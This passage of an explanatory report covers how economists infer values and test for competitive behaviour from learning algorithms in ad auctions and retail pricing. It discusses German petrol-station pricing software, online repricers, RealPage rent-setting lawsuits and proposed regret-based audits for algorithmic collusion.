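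Half of the groups played a generalised second-price auction and the rest played a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each advertiser pays for the clicks that the others lose because of its presence, so bidding one's true value is always best. Bids did not settle in either format. Participants changed them more often as the game went on, even when they knew their values and truthful bidding was optimal. Only 13% of the generalised second-price auctions had bids that fitted the standard equilibrium without adjustment.

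Participants reduced their regret over time. In the second half of the game, they earned about 10–20% less than the best constant bid would have earned, depending on the auction format and on whether they had been told their value. The shortfall was less than 6% for participants with the highest value and more than half for those with the lowest. A person with the lowest value does best by accepting the worst position, and Nisan and Noti think that the frustration of losing led these participants to overbid. Their large percentage loss amounted to few coins, because the worst positions earn little anyway.

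In the generalised second-price auctions, the regret method's estimates were off by 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium, though only the difference from 30.6% was statistically significant. In the other format, its error was 23.4%, and it did as well as averaging each person's bids. Assuming less than equilibrium therefore did not reduce accuracy, but none of the methods was very precise. The regret method worked worst for people with the lowest value. In the generalised second-price auctions, it estimated their value at 137% of the truth on average, or about 29 coins instead of 21.

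This result suggests another explanation for the regret on Bing. An advertiser with high regret may be one that values clicks less than its rivals do but overbids anyway, rather than one that is new to the market. Software may be less prone than people to overbid in this way, though people set the software's goals.

### Predicting the next bid

Predicting bids that the analyst has not yet seen is a stricter test, because a value chosen to explain past bids can still give poor forecasts. Noti and Syrgkanis ran this test on 12 popular Bing keywords. They estimated each advertiser's value from its regret, giving more weight to values that implied less regret, and then assumed that the advertiser updated its bid by gradient descent:

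next bid = current bid + η × (extra profit per extra dollar of bid)

Suppose an advertiser bids $2 and would have earned $0.30 more in the last hour for each extra dollar of bid. If η is 0.5, it raises its next bid by 0.5 × $0.30, to $2.15. The researchers estimated η from each advertiser's past bids.

They compared this model with forecasting methods that use only past bids, and with a best-response model, in which the advertiser always switches to the bid that would have been best in the previous hour. They first trained the models on 90% of each advertiser's hours and predicted the rest. They then trained them on night-time bids and predicted daytime ones, using only days on which an advertiser bid clearly more than at night. The table gives the average error, without outliers:

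| Prediction method | Information used | Ordinary hours | Day from night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Linear model | past bids | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Gradient descent | profit from other bids | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Cautious best response | profit from other bids | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| Best response | profit from other bids | 27.4% | 19.7% |

The errors in the two columns are not directly comparable, because the daytime forecasts covered fewer hours. In ordinary conditions, an advertiser's recent bids predicted its next ones slightly better than the learning models did, but the learning models were better when conditions changed. Advertisers did not switch to the best reply each hour, contrary to the best-response model's assumption.

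Hartline describes this as predicting behaviour when, for example, the supply of slots changes. But the test used an ordinary daily pattern, and Bing did not change the supply or the auction rules for it. The learning models also had an advantage because they used data on how clicks and costs changed during the day. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave a neural network the same data, its error was only slightly higher than gradient descent's. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from market data rather than the theory of regret.

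The results also don't show which algorithm advertisers use. The "cautious" version of best response, which penalises large changes in the bid, did about as well as gradient descent in both tests. Even follow-the-leader had an error of 16.8% in the daytime test. Advertisers may use any of these rules, or software that works differently.

### Advertisers with other goals

The estimated values depend on the assumption that advertisers maximise profit. Suppose the advertiser in the five-auction log instead wants as many slots as possible, as long as their total value is at least what it pays. It won four slots for $14, so each must be worth at least $3.50 to it. If a slot were worth $4 or more, it could have won all five with a constant bid of $4. Its bids therefore suggest a value between $3.50 and $4, about half of the standard method's $7.

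Noti and Syrgkanis found signs that real advertisers have goals besides profit. They added a term to the advertiser's objective for its visibility, the share of available clicks its ad receives. This reduced the median prediction error from 9.3% to 7.8% and improved the predictions for 68% of advertisers. These advertisers may value visibility as well as clicks, although a model with two extra parameters should fit somewhat better anyway.

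Budgets cause a similar problem. Suppose the same advertiser had a budget of exactly $14. With a constant bid of $4, it would have spent $12 on the first three slots and had too little left for a fourth. No constant bid would then have won more than four slots, so any value of $8 or more, however high, fits the log with zero regret.

*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) reports this problem in advertising auctions run by Zillow, a property website. Most bidders spent their whole budgets, so their bids gave no upper limit on their values. Software that paces spending makes this common, since it bids low to stay within the budget, whatever the value. Many of the Zillow bidders also had high regret relative to their values.

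### Assuming the algorithm

An analyst can also start from a specific algorithm and look for the values that would lead it to produce the observed bids. Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023), in *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, did this at Amazon's advertising business, with aggregated bids for two search queries on a large e-commerce site. They simulated advertisers that use exponential weights and adjusted their values in repeated rounds:

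1. Start by assuming that each advertiser's value equals its observed bid.
2. Run the simulation and see what an advertiser with each value would bid.
3. Divide the simulated bid by the value to find how far the advertiser shades its bid.
4. Divide the observed bid by this ratio, and move the assumed value a fifth of the way to the result.

For example, suppose a simulated advertiser with an assumed value of $1 bids $0.60, but the observed bid is $0.90. The ratio of simulated bid to value is 0.6, so the target value is $0.90 divided by 0.6, or $1.50. The assumed value then moves part of the way to the target, rising to $1.10. The inferred values settled after a few rounds, even for the query with many bidders and a realistic pricing rule.

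Chen and colleagues had no true values to compare with these estimates, which depend on the learning algorithm they assumed. They used exponential weights because a version of Exp3 produced bids that were too scattered, although Exp3's limited feedback is closer to what real advertisers see. A platform that assumed the wrong algorithm could choose the wrong auction. In an invented market with three advertisers and two search queries, second-price auctions earned about 24% more than first-price auctions when the advertisers used exponential weights, but about 39% less when they used the Exp3 version.

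The simulated advertisers also differ from Nisan and Noti's participants. In the fitted second-price auction, simulated advertisers with low values bid less than their value, probably because they rarely win and so learn little, whereas participants with low values bid more than their value.

### The move to first-price auctions

The switch away from second-price auctions in display advertising shows learning more directly, because exchanges and websites changed the rules on known dates. They switched partly because second-price auctions let the winner keep the gap between the top two bids, which was sometimes as much as 70%. Sellers had responded to this gap by raising price floors close to the highest bid, and some advertisers suspected that exchanges set these floors after seeing the bids.

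If one advertiser values a slot at $6 and the next at $4, a second-price auction sells it for $4. If the exchange switches to first-price and nobody changes their bid, the price jumps to $6. As the winner learns to bid below its value, the price falls back towards $4. If bidders moved to the new equilibrium immediately, the price would be stable from the first day.

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studies four such switches on the exchange run by Xandr, formerly AppNexus. It compares prices on websites that switched with those on websites that had not. In September 2017, for example, the average price on 160 switching sites rose from $0.61 to $0.85 per thousand ads, while the price on 38 similar sites fell by 8%. A second method gives more weight to comparison sites whose earlier prices had moved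 in the same way as prices on the switching sites.

| Switch | Initial price rise, simple comparison | Initial price rise, weighted comparison | Later prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017, 160 sites | 73% | 43% | still higher after two months |
| September 2019, 44 sites | 34% | 25% | back to about the old level after 10 weeks |
| April 2020, 15 sites | 41% | 25% | back to about the old level after 15 weeks |
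| June 2020, one site | 63% | none | no clear effect in the weighted comparison |

The 2019 and 2020 switches suggest that many bidders shaded too little at first and then learned to shade more. By June 2020 they may already have learned this from other sites, but one site is too little evidence to tell. The evidence that prices fell gradually is also mixed. In some versions of the analysis, prices in the 2019 group rose again after 10 weeks, which Goke and colleagues cannot clearly explain. As a check, they repeated the simple comparison with false switch dates a year earlier and found no price jump.

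Advertisers spending fixed budgets on fewer ads cannot alone explain the higher prices. In three of the four cases, the switch did not reduce the number of ads sold. In the 2019 group, the number of ads sold per day fell by 43%, and revenue fell by 31% despite the higher price per ad. If advertisers had spent fixed budgets on fewer ads, revenue would not have fallen.

Some bidders adapted better than others. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers that used the exchange's own bidding algorithm than for those that used other software. Larger bidders did not consistently adapt better than smaller ones.

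Learning may have taken so long more because of how quickly companies updated their software and instructions than because of how quickly an algorithm can learn. A shortage of data probably does not explain the delay, since the 2019 group alone sold about 1.7 million ads a day after the switch, or roughly 120 million in ten weeks.

Goke and colleagues have only daily totals, not individual bids, so they infer learning from prices. They also cannot see unsold slots or reserve prices, so they cannot test whether the two formats earn the same revenue per slot offered. Alcobendas and Zeithammer, whom they cite, did have individual bids, from one website that switched formats in early 2019. Three months after the switch, bids for about half of the ads were still too high.

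## Retail price data and tests for competitive pricing

Petrol stations and online shops post their prices, so economists can follow what happens when real firms start using pricing software. But economists usually cannot see which firms use the software, what each unit costs the seller or how many units the seller sells. A field study's reliability depends mostly on how it deals with this missing information.

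### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but stations can also use the reports to monitor each other's prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records for every German station from 2016 to 2018 to study the effect of pricing software that became widely available there in 2017.

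No public record lists the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, describe the procedure in a summary of the study:

1. For each station, measure four habits: how often it changes its price, how fast it responds to competitors, and how strongly its price reacts to the cost of crude oil and to local weather.
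2. For each habit, find the week with the sharpest statistical break.
3. Count the station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fall within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the new tools.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station may buy software when its local market is already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption using an instrumental variable, the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise software across the chain, and that decision should have little to do with conditions at any one station.

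| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters | up about 15% |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | no significant change |
| Markets with two stations, one adopts | no change |
| Markets with two stations, both adopt | up about 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre |

The first row comes from the final version of the study and the others from a 2021 draft. In the draft, Assad and colleagues identified adopters by three habits instead of four, counted 30% of stations as adopters and put the average increase at 9%. The average effect depends on how adopters are identified, but the contrast between one adopter and two is more stable. In the final version, margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all of them adopted. In the draft, prices in two-station markets where both stations adopted rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

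### Why both stations have to adopt

The logit market shows why one adopter might not be enough. Suppose the two sellers are petrol stations that both charge the monopoly price of 1.93, and that the profits given earlier are hourly. One station cuts its price to 1.66 for a day. It earns 41.2 an hour instead of 33.7 until its rival matches the cut, and 29.2 an hour after that. The cut raises its profit for the day only if the rival takes more than nine hours to match it.

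A manager who checks competitors' prices once a day responds too slowly to deter a rival from cutting its price, while software that responds within an hour makes the cut unprofitable. If only one of two stations has the software, that station can still gain by undercutting the other, so the high price does not last. If both have it, neither gains by undercutting.

The German stations behaved roughly in this way. In the 2021 draft, after both stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately when its rival did. Their response to price increases did not change. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted it, which Assad and colleagues interpret as the time the software needed to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

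If so, it learned much faster than the simulated Q-learners, which would have needed 97 years of hourly price changes. Commercial software has a head start because vendors train it on historical prices and sales before it sets any prices.

### Other explanations for the German result

Better prediction of demand and wholesale costs cannot easily explain the rise in margins. If it did, stations without competitors should have gained as well, but in the draft their margins did not change significantly and their highest prices fell. A station that adopted the software alone in a two-station market should also have gained.

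Common software is harder to rule out. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations buy from the same vendor, a single program may set both prices, or may use one client's private sales data to set the other's price. Separate programs that learned not to undercut each other would produce the same pattern, with higher margins only where both stations adopt pricing software. The price records do not show which software a station uses, and Clark and Ershov call for regulators to take a census of it.

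A third problem is that the test for adoption may not distinguish learning software from a simple rule, such as matching the cheapest rival within minutes, which would also make a station change its price more often and respond faster. The instrument has a weakness too, because a brand may change its pricing policy at the same time as it promotes the software. As a check, Assad and colleagues predicted adoption from the quality of local broadband, which does not depend on the brand, and found similar but somewhat larger effects. The evidence is fairly strong that margins rose because both stations changed how they price, but it does not establish that their software learned to collude.

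Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, observes directly which algorithm each Swedish petrol station used, and when, from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. They changed their prices much more often after adopting it, and their margins were on average somewhat lower. They charged relatively more during the afternoon peak, as one would expect if AI helped them forecast demand better.

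The Swedish and German results do not conflict. Sweden had so few AI stations that most of them probably faced rivals without AI, and Assad and colleagues found no increase in that case either. Friberg also found that algorithms respond to price cuts faster than people do where a station has only one competitor within a ten-minute drive. But three of Sweden's four major chains use rule-based algorithms from outside providers. Fast responses are therefore weaker evidence of learning, because stations can punish undercutting quickly with software that does not learn.

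### Repricing cycles in online shops

Many online sellers use repricers, programs that follow a rule such as "charge slightly less than the cheapest rival". *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* examines e-commerce sellers before and after they start using a repricer. On average, the sellers cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

Vendors of repricing software then developed "resetting" strategies to escape these price wars. The program raises its price at regular intervals to get its rivals to follow, and the study finds that this works. Suppose the two logit sellers take turns changing their prices, one seller each hour, and each undercuts the other by 5 cents. Starting from 1.93, nine cuts bring the price to 1.48, almost the competitive level. If the next seller then resets to 1.93, the cycle starts again. Nine out of ten moves are price cuts,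 but the average price is just over 1.70, about halfway between the competitive and the monopoly price.

A short study of repricers could therefore find the price war but miss the resets. Sellers also choose when to start using a repricer. A seller that wants to clear its stock might buy one at a time when it would have cut its prices anyway, so the software may not have caused all of the initial fall.

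Fisher (2025), in an article for the American Antitrust Institute, argues that the price cuts from real pricing algorithms are short-lived and give way to higher prices. Fisher also claims that no pricing tool could be profitable if it lowered prices in all conditions. This second claim is too strong, because a tool that undercuts rivals can raise its owner's profit while lowering the market price.

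### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple algorithms can raise prices without collusion. They collected more than 3.5 million hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from five large online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at its own regular interval, and the faster ones appeared to use automated rules that responded to rivals' prices.

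In the logit market, suppose seller 1 changes its price once a week, while seller 2's software finds the best reply within an hour. Seller 1 knows that if it raises its price, seller 2 will too. Given this, seller 1's best price is about 1.64, and seller 2's best reply is 1.55.

| | Price | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both reprice at the same time | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| Slow seller | 1.64 | 23.7 |
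| Fast seller | 1.55 | 29.5 |

Both prices are above the competitive level, and neither seller threatens the other or gives up any profit. The fast seller has the lower price and earns more, so it has no reason to slow down. Brown and MacKay find that algorithms in such markets also widen price differences and lead to larger price increases from mergers.

The hourly data show that retailers reprice at different speeds. The claim that these differences raise prices depends more on the model, because fast and slow retailers may also differ in their costs, product ranges or customers.

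Zhao and Berman (2025) study Amazon sellers whose algorithms choose both prices and advertising in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, they find that prices rise above the competitive level when shoppers compare more products. Shoppers typically look at only 15 products, but they compare more when buying electronics than when buying toothpaste, where advertising matters more. A regulator that studied one category could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another.

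### Rental software and the law

Landlords in the United States use software from RealPage to set rents. Clark and Ershov report that by 2023, tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits claiming that it let property owners coordinate on higher rents. Hotel operators in Las Vegas face a similar suit. These cases concern a common vendor that pools its clients' private data, an explanation that could not be ruled out with the German data. The accusations are about how the software works and do not measure how much it raised rents.

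Under competition law in the United States and many other places, the legality of collusion depends on whether firms made an agreement. The Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without communicating, is "not in itself unlawful". The law can reach RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, because a vendor can carry information between competitors. The Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords used its software to share confidential data and align their rents. San Francisco banned the use of algorithms to set rents that year, and California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. A federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, went to the Senate's Judiciary Committee in January 2025. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*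 (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the new laws and the bill as attempts to suppress implicit communication between algorithms.

### An audit of the seller's own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to test each seller's prices instead of looking for an agreement between sellers. A seller passes if its swap regret is low, meaning that its prices were close to the best replies to the market it faced. The regulator needs neither the seller's code nor its rivals' data. The test uses records from the real market, so a seller cannot pass by behaving well only in a laboratory test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

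For each round, the seller records the probability with which its algorithm could have chosen each price, the price it drew and the number of units it sold. The regulator then takes four steps:

1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at every price. As in Exp3, divide the sales at the price it charged by the probability of that price, and record 0 for the others.
2. Use these estimates to calculate the seller's swap regret.
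3. Repeat this for every cost per unit that the seller could plausibly have, and keep the lowest regret. Nekipelov and colleagues infer advertisers' values from bids in the same way.
4. Add a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice the target regret.

Suppose a logit seller charges 1.93 in 95% of rounds and 1.66 in the other 5%, chosen at random, while its rival always charges 1.93. From the rounds at 1.66, the regulator can estimate that this price earns the seller 41.2 per round, compared with 33.7 at 1.93. Charging 1.66 instead of 1.93 would have earned the seller an extra 7.5 per round in 95% of rounds, so its average swap regret is about 7.1 and it fails the test.

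A test for static regret would be too weak, because some sellers know things about their customers that the regulator does not. Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example in which customers value each of two products at anything from 0 to 1, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 recognises customers who value both products at 0.50 or less, charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66. With a cost of 0.10, seller 1 earns about 0.178 per customer, more than the 0.177 it would have earned with the best single price, so it has no static regret. But it would have earned another 0.013 per customer by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66, so it does have swap regret.

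### How much data the audit needs

The number of rounds that is enough for a reliable verdict is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of price levels, P is the highest price, r is the target regret, π is the smallest probability with which the seller charges any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. A seller with regret below r then passes with probability 1 − α, and one with regret above 2r fails with the same probability.

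With 10 price levels, a highest price of 1, a target regret of 0.05, a 5% chance of error and a seller who charges every price at least 5% of the time, the last two factors are 40,000 and 441. Twice their product is about 35 million, and multiplying by the logarithm gives about 290 million.

| Minimum probability of each price | Share of rounds with random prices | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 290 million |
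| 1% | 10% | 6.8 billion |
| 0.5% | 5% | 27 billion |

The first row needs less data but gives up more profit. Trying each of 10 prices 5% of the time uses half of all rounds and can add as much as 0.5 to regret, ten times the target. Only the last row keeps the added regret within the target.

A seller that changes its price every hour would need 33,000 years to complete 290 million rounds. A website that drew a new price for each of its million daily visitors would need about ten months. These are worst-case figures, and a careful regulator could probably manage with fewer rounds. Still, the audit suits large online markets, not petrol stations. The German records also could not support it because they contain prices but not sales.

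### Prices the seller never tries

Many sellers have good reasons to avoid some prices. A shop that charges 2.99 but never 3.00 would fail the original audit however competitive it was, because that audit required sellers to try every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For a price the seller never uses, the regulator assumes the highest sales that the records allow. Since a higher price cannot sell more units, the shop would sell at most as many units at 3.00 as at 2.99, so its regret rises by no more than a cent per unit.

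Large gaps in the prices a seller has tried count more against it in the refined audit. A seller with logit demand that always charges the competitive price of 1.47 has no regret, but it fails this audit. Its records do not rule out that all 100 customers would have bought at 1.40, which would have earned 40 instead of 22.3. To show that it could not have earned more, the seller has to try some lower prices. It can skip those below 1.22, where even selling to all 100 customers would earn less than 22.3. The audit puts the burden of proof on the seller, and the three researchers show that no audit that reliably catches high regret can be more lenient.

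The refined audit also works without the exact probabilities if the seller's algorithm changes them slowly. The regulator can then instead use how often the seller charged each price over a period of time.

### A colluding seller that looks expensive to run

The main weakness of testing with price data is that the data don't include the seller's cost. In the logit market, two sellers with a cost of 1 charge 1.93 if they act as a monopoly, and two competing sellers with a cost of 1.53 would charge the same price. A regulator that cannot rule out a cost of 1.53 therefore has to let the colluding pair pass the test.

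Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that a seller charging more than the competitive price can pass an audit without trying to deceive the regulator. They ran two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 for a million rounds, and repeated the experiment 100 times. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. If the audit passes sellers with regret below 0.006, this seller fails when the regulator knows its cost and passes when the regulator considers 0.30 plausible.

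The three researchers suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, and that software vendors record the costs their clients enter. Both remedies are more complicated than a test that uses only prices and sales.

The audit can also fail sellers few people would accuse of collusion. The slow seller in the example based on Brown and MacKay's work charges 1.64 because it expects its fast rival to follow. If the rival's price had stayed at 1.55, charging 1.50 would have earned 25.4 instead of 23.7, so the slow seller has swap regret. The fast seller has none, although it earns more from the high prices. Hartline accepts that the audit fails sellers like the slow one, as it does sellers that are merely bad at setting prices.

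### Learning without exchanging information

The audit and the new laws can pull in opposite directions. Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue in their 2026 paper that a ban on all implicit information between algorithms would also ban competitive learning. Their proof uses a learner with three actions in a market with two states:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
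| State 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the market is in state 1 for 500 rounds and then in state 2 for 500. A learner with no swap regret plays action 1 in the first half and earns 250. It can play action 1 for at most 250 rounds of the second half, because beyond that it would have earned more by replacing action 1 with action 3 throughout. It then has to play action 2, which earns 1 per round, so it ends with at least 250. Playing any single action in all 1,000 rounds would have earned at most 0.

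The learner does better than any fixed action because its past payoffs contain valuable information about the market. When the market consists of another learning algorithm, that information is about a competitor. The three researchers prove that for a broad class of algorithms, including exponential weights, there are games in which a learner without swap regret necessarily gains from such information.

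The proof covers specially constructed games, as they acknowledge, and does not show how often ordinary markets are like this. It is an argument against a blanket ban, not against all rules on data. They recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of software that combines competitors' confidential data, the subject of the RealPage lawsuits.
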